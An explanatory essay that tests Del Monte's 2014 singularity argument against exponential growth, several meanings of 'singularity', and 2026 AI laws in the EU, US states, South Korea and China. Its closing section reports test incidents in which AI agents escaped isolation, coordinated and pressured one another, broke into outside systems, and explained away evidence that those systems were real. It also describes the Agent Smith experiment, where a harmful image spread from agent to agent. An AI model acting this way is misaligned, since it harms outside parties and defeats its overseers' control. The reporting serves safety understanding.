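# No legal limit on machine intelligence, and the argument that exponential growth leads to a singularity

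## The argument and what its terms mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and people can no longer foresee what comes next. Mathematicians, computer scientists and novelists have discussed the idea since the 1950s, and they disagree over what the word means, when such a point might come and whether it will come at all. In a telephone interview in July 2014, Louis Del Monte, a physicist who had led microelectronics development at IBM and Honeywell, gave a short argument for expecting it. Business Insider India published the interview as *By 2045, Physicist Says 'The Top Species Will No Longer Be Humans'* (2014). "Today there's no legislation regarding how much intelligence a machine can have," Del Monte said, and none on how interconnected a machine can be. He said that if this continues, the "exponential trend"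 will bring the singularity at about the time most experts predict, and from then on the top species will be machines.

The interview followed Del Monte's book *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2013), which he described as "a warning". Other outlets reprinted the interview almost word for word, including Gizmodo in Australia and The Journal in Ireland, which used the headline *'Machines, not humans will be dominant by 2045'*.

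Del Monte traced his concern to a 2009 experiment in Lausanne, Switzerland, which Emerj describes in its interview with him. Researchers programmed small robots to look for food and switch on a light when they found it, so that others could join them. They then copied the programs of the highest-scoring robots into the next generation. A lit robot drew a crowd that pushed it off the food, so programs that kept the light off scored better. After about 50 generations some robots had stopped signalling, and by the 200th none signalled. Del Monte took this as a sign that machines can acquire something like self-preservation, though selection on the score would produce the same behavior without any motive in the robots.

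He feared that advanced machines "might view us the same way we view harmful insects", because humans start wars, hold enough weapons to destroy the world twice over and write computer viruses. In his scenario, which does not involve a war, machines first serve as useful tools, and by the end of the century most people have become cyborgs, part human and part machine, drawn by the promise of immortality.

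The average estimate for the singularity in the 2014 interview was 2040, with no source given for the estimates, and Del Monte allowed that it might be as late as 2045. A year later, in *Hard-Wired AI*, he told Faggella (2015) that machines would equal a human mind between 2025 and 2030 and become more intelligent than the whole human race between 2040 and 2045. He also said that he did not want to halt AI or limit its intelligence. He wanted safeguard circuits in the hardware to block harmful actions, and treaties on autonomous weapons. So, at least by 2015, he was not calling for a legal limit on intelligence, although his remark about missing legislation reads that way.

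### The argument as six premises

Del Monte's few sentences contain the following argument:

1. No law limits how intelligent a machine may be, or how interconnected.
2. The law will stay that way.
3. Machine intelligence is growing exponentially and will go on doing so.
4. Growth of that kind leads to the singularity.
5. The singularity will come at roughly the date most experts expect, between 2040 and 2045.
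6. From then on machines, and no longer humans, will hold the dominant position.

Premise 1, that no law sets a limit, is about current law, so one can check it by reading statutes and regulations. It covers both intelligence and interconnection, and a country could limit either without limiting the other. Del Monte did not define interconnection, but the natural reading is the set of links through which an AI system reaches the internet, other AI systems, or physical and critical equipment. Premise 2, that the law will stay as it is, is a forecast about legislatures, so reading current law cannot confirm it.

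To assess premise 3, exponential growth, somebody has to choose a quantity, record it over time and judge whether the pattern will last. Del Monte spoke of a trend without naming the quantity. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) lists intelligence itself, computations per second for a fixed sum of money, economic output and the density of energy flow as candidates. The choice of scale also matters. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) points out that intelligence that grows exponentially on one scale grows linearly if one measures its logarithm instead.

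The step from growth to singularity (premise 4) is mathematical, once "singularity" has a fixed meaning. The date (premise 5) depends on the measurement, the mathematics, and how far machines still have to go. The loss of human dominance (premise 6) is a claim about power. A machine might be more intelligent than everyone alive and still control very little, so this step also needs an account of what machines could and would do.

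The absence of a legal limit removes one possible obstacle to growth, but it doesn't cause growth. Other obstacles remain, such as the cost of chips, the supply of electricity and the difficulty of the research. The argument that exponential growth will continue therefore needs an unstated premise, that nothing else will stop it either.

Del Monte said what would follow if no law limited machine intelligence, which leaves open whether such a law would prevent it. If a legislature passed a cap, premise 2 would be false, but the singularity might still arrive, perhaps in another country. The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) expected this in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, arguing that forbidding such machines only ensures that someone else gets them first. Whether the measurement and the mathematics are right therefore does not depend on the law. The predicted date depends on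 both of them, but even if they are wrong, machines could come to dominate on a different schedule.

### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every period. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts stand behind much popular writing on the subject, puts it in terms of multiplication: linear growth repeatedly adds a constant and exponential growth repeatedly multiplies by one, as Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, explains. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to become twice as large, and under exponential growth it stays the same however large the quantity has become. If *T* is the doubling time and *A*₀ the starting level, the level after *t* years is

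*A*(*t*) = *A*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*).

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) uses the example of a machine that starts with a score of 1, where the human level is 100, and doubles its score every 18 months, or about 59% growth a year. The score runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, so the machine passes the human level during the seventh doubling, about ten years after the start. If it instead gained one point every 18 months, it would reach 8 by the end of the seventh period and need almost 150 years to get to 100.

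Most of the rise in exponential growth comes at the end. In Kurzweil's parable, lily pads cover less than 1% of a lake, so the owner thinks it is safe to go on vacation. Seven doublings later, they cover the whole lake.

The same example shows that an exponential trend gives a date only if one also knows where the threshold lies. If the human level were 1,000 instead of 100, the machine would need a little over three more doublings, or about five more years. The uncertainty can be much larger than that. Kendiukhov cites estimates of the brain's processing speed from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations per second. With a doubling time of 18 months, a machine would take about 57 years to get from the lowest estimate to the highest.

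Del Monte's threshold is higher still, since he meant the combined intelligence of all humans. There is no agreed way to add minds together, but a crude estimate can assume that their intelligence simply sums. About 7.3 billion people were alive in 2015, so going from one person's intelligence to everyone's would take about 33 doublings, or 49 years at 18 months each. Del Monte put about 15 years between a machine equal to one human mind and a machine ahead of all humanity, which would require a doubling every five and a half months. Either he had in mind a much faster trend than the one in Kendiukhov's illustration, or growth would have to speed up along the way, or human intelligence does not simply sum.

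One candidate for the quantity that doubles is training compute, which engineers can count. Developers train an AI model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers using large quantities of data, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. People usually write it as a power of ten. For example, 10^25 operations is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of a report by more than 100 experts, lists exponential growth in computing power since 2012 as one driver of recent progress, along with better algorithms and larger, higher-quality datasets. However, training compute measures only what goes into a model, not what the model can do afterwards.

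An AI agent is a system that works toward a goal over many steps, such as by running programs, searching the web or sending messages, without a person directing each step. The word "interconnected" matters in practice because an agent can act only on what it can reach. A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. By that definition, a superintelligence could exist before Del Monte's singularity, because a machine might outperform every individual expert and still fall short of what eight billion people can do together.

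### Three senses of "singularity"

The word goes back to the 1950s. In Stanislaw Ulam's later paraphrase of a conversation, the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of ever faster technological progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge, who quotes the passage, thinks von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, not the creation of superhuman intellect. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) argued that such an intellect would lead to an intelligence explosion, though he did not call it a singularity. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". His argument relies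 on this feedback, not on extending a trend line. Forethought's later *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* considers feedback from improvements in chip technology and chip production as well as software. Good was more hopeful than Del Monte. He thought that humanity's survival depended on building such a machine early, and that it would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

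Vinge's singularity is a limit on prediction. He wrote in 1993 that once something more intelligent than humans drives events, we reach "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity and saw several ways it could arise. One was AI. Another was that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity, which is relevant to Del Monte's worry about interconnected machines. Vinge used a trend in computer hardware to estimate when the singularity would come, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, but he did not think anyone could use a trend to predict what would happen afterward.

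Kurzweil recast the singularity as the outcome of accelerating change, a period in which technology advances so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life. He derived a date of about 2045 from long records of falling computing costs. He also expects a different outcome from Del Monte. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he describes people merging with AI and multiplying their own intelligence, so no separate machine species replaces humans as the top species.

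Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that the modest versions of these ideas support one another, but the strong versions conflict. Anyone who extends today's curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, makes predictions that Vinge's strong thesis rules out. They also assume that the old pace will hold after smarter minds take over the research, which contradicts the idea of an intelligence explosion.

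Del Monte's 2014 argument uses Kurzweil's method, since it depends entirely on an exponential trend continuing. Its endpoint is closer to Vinge's, a threshold where machines overtake people. That threshold is "our own intelligence" in the publisher's description of his book, but rose to the combined intelligence of the world in the interview. Del Monte added Good's loop in 2015, when he told Faggella that a machine in 2040 might develop the next one without human intervention, and that one the next, until people no longer understood how the machines worked. Together, these statements define his singularity as the point at which machine intelligence exceeds that of all humans combined and its further course cannot be predicted.

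Some authors use "singularity" in a stricter sense, as in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), where it means infinite progress in finite time. Kendiukhov calls this a "strong" singularity and machines merely overtaking human intelligence a "weak" one. Del Monte and Kurzweil both describe weak singularities, which don't require anything to become infinite. Kurzweil says explicitly that exponential growth does not imply infinity.

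By 2026 people were using the word even more loosely. In July Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that we are now in the singularity, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in May that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". Shivam compares the two statements in *AI singularity explained* and concludes that they describe different positions with the same vocabulary. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 477* (2026) that we are in the singularity's early stages, when introducing a lecture to economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. Hassabis's and Clark's descriptions suggest a period, which is how Kurzweil uses the term. Del Monte uses it for a threshold, which has no early stages, though people might not notice the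 moment of crossing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, compares it to falling into a black hole, where everything still looks the same after the traveler passes the point of no return.

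## Checking whether any law caps machine intelligence

Del Monte's first premise, that no law limits how intelligent a machine may be, is the easiest of the six to check, though it takes more work than it did in 2014. Governments have since passed several laws on advanced AI, and some contain figures that look like limits, such as 10^25 or 10^26 operations of training compute. A legal cap is a binding rule that forbids building or running an AI system above a stated level, so these figures are caps only if developers may not exceed them. A single cap would make the premise false wherever it applied.

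### Four questions to ask of each law

1. What triggers the law? It might be an amount of training compute, a score on a test, the developer's revenue or a particular use.
2. Does it forbid something, or only require something?
3. Who enforces it, and with what penalty?
4. What happens to a developer who complies fully and then builds a more capable system?

The answer to the last question determines whether the law is a cap. If it is, the developer has now broken the law, however careful the work was. Most other rules would only require the developer to file new paperwork before continuing.

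A law on AI could contain any of five kinds of rule, which are easier to tell apart using buildings as an example. A city that forbids any building over 100 meters has a cap. If it allows taller buildings only with a permit, it has a license. If owners of buildings over 100 meters must file a fire plan and hold drills, the city has a reporting threshold. A rule against casinos in buildings of any height is a ban on a particular use. If the city invites builders to show their plans to the fire department before construction, it has a voluntary scheme. Only the cap and the license can limit a building's height, and the license's effect depends on how often officials refuse permits.

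A reader who looks at the number in a law but not at what the law requires can easily mistake a reporting threshold for a ceiling. Other easy mistakes are using a text that the legislature has since amended and assuming that a signed law is already in force. A rule that looks absolute may exempt research or the military. Bills and draft treaties that would create a cap bind nobody until governments adopt them.

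### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Under *Article 51* of the Act, such a model is classed as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also place a model in this class by its own decision.

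A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will meet it, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The developer may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the class, but the developer may still sell it.

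The act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as the best models improve, so it identifies the leading models without limiting how capable they can become. A cap would forbid anyone from exceeding a level of capability that they could otherwise exceed. Article 51 also requires the Commission to adjust the compute figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, so that threshold would follow the technology too.

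Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. In an extreme case, a provider that could not make a model acceptably safe might have no lawful way to sell it in Europe. But the model's danger would be the obstacle, and a more intelligent model with better safeguards could still be sold.

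The act bans some AI systems outright, such as those that manipulate people into significantly harmful decisions and those that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. These took effect on December 2, 2026. They ban particular uses, whether the system is a crude image generator or a superintelligence. The regulation's preamble states that the new prohibition should not prevent providers from developing the technical capability to generate images and video. The regulation also postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

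### Whether the EU can stop a model

The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, and one of them comes closer to a cap than anything described above. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" where "necessary and appropriate".

Several steps would normally come before that. The European Commission says it starts with technical discussions with the provider and uses its formal powers if those are not enough. It can demand documents and, if they are insufficient, evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets it ask for access through a programming interface or to the source code. It may then open a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission makes binding.

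A provider that refuses a request to withdraw a model risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The provider can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

The power to take a model off the European market falls well short of a cap on machine intelligence. It depends on a decision about a particular model, and no level of capability triggers that decision automatically. A company that withdrew a model in Europe could go on running it in the United States. A withdrawal also doesn't forbid the company to train a better model.

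The act also does not apply to research, testing or development before a model's release, although the duty to notify can arise during training. A company cannot avoid the act simply by keeping a model in-house. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as covered if the company uses it in internal processes essential to a product or service for others, or in ways that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that only helps researchers develop its successor could still fall outside the act. The act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

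So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. In late August 2026 its AI Office, which supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluation, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect. That number suggests the unit can examine only a few models closely at a time.

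### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tuned with another 3 × 10^25 would be covered, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

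Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heavier duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, publish a transparency report before releasing a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also lists protection for whistleblowers. The state's attorney general enforces the law, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the threshold.

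SB 53 has a little more force than a typical reporting rule because the attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. A company that promised in its framework not to train beyond a certain level could therefore be penalized for doing so. But the company writes the framework and can remove the limit whenever it wants, provided it publishes the change and its reasons.

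The law's drafters considered stronger measures. The law firm Steptoe notes that earlier proposals included outside audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI systems. A kill switch would let someone turn off a system but would not forbid anyone to build it. In the findings attached to the final text of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature describes the law's aim as more transparency and accepts that further legislation may be needed for dangerous models from smaller companies.

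The date of the text matters for New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, because Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended version as a substantial overhaul. The original combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost of more than $100 million. The final version follows California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). It also uses California's $500 million revenue test for large developers.

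The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a developer's first violation from $10 million in the December text to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and Davis Polk notes that the attorney general can also enforce some of its duties. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026) in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

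Both states therefore have reporting thresholds. A large developer that publishes its framework, reports incidents and keeps its promises is allowed to train a model with a hundred times the compute, and must produce the same kinds of documents for it.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Its implementing decree uses 10^26 operations of training compute as the main test for whether the act's safety duties apply. Developers above that level must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor for accidents and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can investigate and order a company to stop or correct a violation. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. A stop order could hurt a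 company far more than the fine, but the ministry issues one in response to a violation. A company that complies faces no ceiling, so this is also a reporting threshold.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public on the mainland. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, the provider must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, officials review such services before launch, which makes this the closest to a licensing requirement among the laws considered here.

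However, the measures set no compute threshold, and a service's potential effect on the public triggers the review. Much of the review concerns content, such as whether a chatbot produces politically forbidden answers, so a far more capable model can pass where a small one fails. The measures also exempt companies and institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public. Officials could use their discretion to hold back a very capable model, as they could under any licensing system, but the measures do not set a capability level at which they must.

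### The US executive order of June 2026

No US federal statute sets a maximum for machine intelligence. The main federal measure on the release of advanced models is an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It directs agencies to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The designation therefore depends on a measured capability, which is closer to intelligence than training compute is, though it covers only one kind of skill.

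Developers whose models cross that threshold can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order sets no penalty for declining. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Even a compulsory 90-day period would have delayed a model's release without limiting its capability.

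The order also bars officials from treating its section on frontier models as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so they cannot use it to turn this voluntary scheme into a licensing system. Congress could still pass a licensing law or a cap on machine intelligence.

### Laws that push the other way

Some American measures make a cap harder to adopt. Montana's Right to Compute Act, signed in April 2025, protects the private ownership and use of computing resources for lawful purposes. Any state or local restriction on that ownership or use must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. American courts use similar language for their strictest test of laws that burden fundamental rights.

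A state agency in Montana would have to meet that test to stop a training run simply because it was large. It might succeed with strong evidence of danger. The act makes a cap harder to impose in Montana, but it does not bind Congress or other states, and Montana's legislature could repeal it.

Federal efforts to override state AI laws could matter more, since California and New York have moved ahead of Congress. In December 2025 President Trump issued an order aimed at limiting state regulation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions the order as part of a continuing dispute over who should govern AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration has also gone to court. Pillsbury (2026) reports that by June 2026 the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic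 discrimination. That law covers unfair treatment by automated systems, not how capable they are.

Pillsbury also describes a bipartisan discussion draft, released in early June, that would create federal rules and temporarily override certain state laws. The draft has no legal force. If enacted, an override broad enough to cover frontier models could remove the reporting thresholds in California and New York and prevent any state from adopting the first cap. Congress could also replace the state laws with stricter federal rules. An override therefore supports Del Monte's second premise, that the law will stay as it is, only if Congress puts nothing in their place.

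### A model with 5 × 10^26 operations

Suppose that in December 2026 an American company with several billion dollars in revenue is training a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^26 operations and plans to sell it worldwide. That is 50 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and five times the 10^26 threshold in California, New York and South Korea. If training runs at a steady rate for 100 days, it passes the EU's threshold after two days and the other after 20. The company knows its plans in advance, so the two weeks it has to notify the European Commission may start before training does.

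| Rule | Kind of rule | What the company must do | Does it forbid the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Reporting threshold, with some banned uses | Notify the Commission, document the model, assess and reduce systemic risks | No, though the Commission can later request its withdrawal from the EU market |
| California SB 53 | Reporting threshold | Publish a risk framework and a transparency report, report serious incidents | No |
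| New York RAISE Act | Reporting threshold | Nothing until January 1, 2027, then duties similar to California's | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Reporting threshold | Assess and reduce risks, monitor for accidents, report to the ministry | No |
| China's generative AI measures | Close to a license for public services | Undergo a security assessment and register before a public launch | Not because of its size or capability, but officials can hold up the launch |
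| US executive order | Voluntary scheme | Nothing. It may offer early access if the model counts as covered | No |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Protection against restrictions | Nothing because of the model's size | No |

The company could choose not to release the model in China and avoid the only review that comes close to requiring permission. If the European Commission asked it to withdraw the model, the company would have to give up European sales or risk a fine, but it could keep the model in use elsewhere.

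Suppose the company complies with all of these laws and then starts training a successor with 5 × 10^27 operations. The new model uses ten times as much computation but crosses no new threshold, because the first model already exceeded all of them. The company repeats the notices, assessments and reports. If the new model is more dangerous, the European duty to reduce risks may require more work, and a regulator may examine the model more closely. None of the seven rules makes the additional intelligence unlawful.

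### Was the claim true, and is it true now?

Del Monte's claim was true in 2014. Existing laws on product safety, privacy and the export of powerful computers could affect an AI project, but no law capped how capable a machine could be.

As of December 2026, none of the laws examined here sets an upper limit on machine intelligence. Del Monte told Business Insider India that there was "no legislation" on the matter, which is still true of these laws if it means that none sets a cap, the claim the argument depends on. It is now false if it means that legislation ignores the subject, since the EU's act singles out models by their capabilities and several other laws use training compute as a stand-in. A smaller country might have a cap that this comparison misses, but it would do little to stop developers in the United States and China, where companies train most of the leading models.

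## Checking whether any law limits how machines are connected

Del Monte's first premise also covers how interconnected a machine can be. "Interconnected" is too vague to look up in a statute, but a law could restrict four more specific things: open access to the internet, links to any number of other AI systems, control of critical infrastructure such as the power grid, and links to weapons. A law limits connection itself if it would prohibit one of these even when the connection was secure and harmed nobody. Otherwise, it regulates only security or consequences.

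### What connection adds to intelligence

A model that only answers questions affects the world through the people who read its answers. The same model can act directly once it has a web browser, a payment account or the controls of a pump, even though it is no more intelligent than before.

Links also let copies of a model divide work. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That equals 880,000 hours, or about a century, of nonstop work by one agent. A lone agent might have needed less time because it would not have duplicated others' work, but it could hardly have finished in four days. Machines could therefore approach Del Monte's threshold, the combined intelligence of all humans, by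 working together in larger numbers as well as by becoming individually more intelligent.

Faults can spread along the same links. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) simulated a million AI agents that chatted in pairs, and gave one of them an image designed to cause harmful behavior. The agents passed the image on, and nearly all of them were affected after about 30 rounds. If each affected agent affects one more per round, the number affected doubles every round and passes a million after 20 rounds. The agents ran on models far weaker than those of 2026, but the same doubling would apply to stronger models that trusted their peers as readily. Hammond and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that groups of agents can fail in ways a single agent can't, such as by colluding.

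### The internet and other AI systems

None of the laws examined here forbids a developer to give an AI system open internet access. Computer misuse laws apply only to what the system does once it is connected. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization, and under Britain's Computer Misuse Act the offender must know that the access is unauthorized. Both laws are hard to apply to AI systems, because a model cannot stand trial and a prosecutor would struggle to prove intent against a company that did not know its model had left its test environment.

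The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is more directly about connection, since it covers hardware and software that can link to a device or network. From December 2027, manufacturers must design such products securely and fix their vulnerabilities. An AI model that customers reach only through a website mostly falls outside the act. Since 2020, California has required makers of connected devices to include reasonable security features. Neither law limits how many secure products a company may connect.

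These laws also don't limit how many AI systems a company may link together. The thresholds for training compute are the same whether a company runs one copy of a model or 10,000. The closest provision is an annex to the EU's AI Act that lists the criteria for deciding whether a model presents systemic risk, including the model's autonomy and "the tools it has access to". More connections could therefore help bring a model under the stricter duties to assess and reduce risk, but the annex sets no maximum.

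### Critical infrastructure

Operators of critical infrastructure already have to secure their networks. The EU's NIS2 directive requires companies in sectors such as energy, transport and water to manage cybersecurity risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid require operators to route outside connections to important control systems through guarded access points.

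Guidance for nuclear power plants comes closest to a real limit on how machines are connected. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes a design in which data can flow out of a plant's most critical systems but not in. An AI system outside a plant built this way could read the plant's sensors but not send it commands. The design restricts connection itself, but only in one industry, and it applies to all computers, whether or not they run AI.

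Another approach is to let AI run infrastructure but ensure that a person can take back control. The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in supplying water, gas or electricity. The rules for these systems have been postponed, but once they take effect, human overseers must be able to interrupt such a system with a stop button or something similar.

The original bill for Montana's Right to Compute Act required operators to be able to disable an AI system's control and return to human control within a reasonable time, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. The section that remains, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only a reasonable risk management policy, which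 the operator may write after the system is running.

In California, a 2026 bill, SB 1011, would have required electric and gas utilities to let qualified staff override automated decisions and to have people review some of those decisions before they took effect (California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, 2026). Its author had it moved to the inactive file on May 28, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026).

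### Weapons

The strongest commitments concern nuclear weapons. All five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes have affirmed human control over these weapons, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. But these states have not agreed on definitions or on how to enforce the principle. Russia has opposed using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law doesn't define it.

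The US Congress wrote a version of the principle into law in December 2024. Section 1638 of that year's defense authorization act makes it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The full text, which CustomsMobile reproduces, also covers checking messages from command authorities. But the section is a statement of policy and sets no penalty. An AI system could also still analyze warnings or suggest targets, as long as people carried out the order.

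Congress is considering a firmer rule. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It does not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting. The draft was not yet law in mid-November, when Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

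For other weapons, the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not clearly define the phrase. The Senate draft would spell this out, for example by requiring that operators can supervise a system and shut it off. It also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. Lawfare reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to put leading AI models on all of the department's networks, including classified ones. The directive and the draft govern who makes a decision, and the military may link as many AI systems to its weapons as it can supervise.

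Taken literally, Del Monte's remark about interconnection was already a little too broad in 2014, because the guidance for nuclear plants dates from 2010. But it was and still is right about the links his argument depends on, which connect AI systems to the internet and to one another.

### The testing incidents of 2026

Four companies disclosed in 2026 that models being tested had reached real outside systems. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, this happened during cybersecurity tests, in which developers ask a model to break into a practice target. OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off some of their usual safeguards to see what the models could do.

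OpenAI made the first disclosure, on July 21. It had meant to keep its test agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but the agents got around both restrictions. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their test. OpenAI later acknowledged that they had also accessed four other services, according to MeriTalk (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found that 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 notes and messages and that 700 had taken part in the attack (ITPro, *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*).

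The agents had set up a message board, where they shared discoveries and divided the work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they also took on one another's goals. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure outside its task, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as if someone in charge had approved. But some agents left the board after noting that the others were acting unethically, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

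In this incident, faults spread through a real network in the way described above. The shared board made the agents more capable but didn't improve their judgment. Many already had the correct answer but kept attacking for days because they wrongly believed the grading program also checked how they had found it. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and has since built more isolated test environments and extended its monitoring.

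Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's model, Claude, broke into the systems of three organizations across six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside testing firm's environment was misconfigured and left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, harmful code from the test ran on 15 outside computers, including one at a security company that Claude had not set out to attack.

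Anthropic first judged these incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic (2026) revised that view, concluding that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. Researchers reran parts of the most worrying incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model mostly kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. So the misconfiguration that made it possible for the model to do harm doesn't explain why it went ahead.

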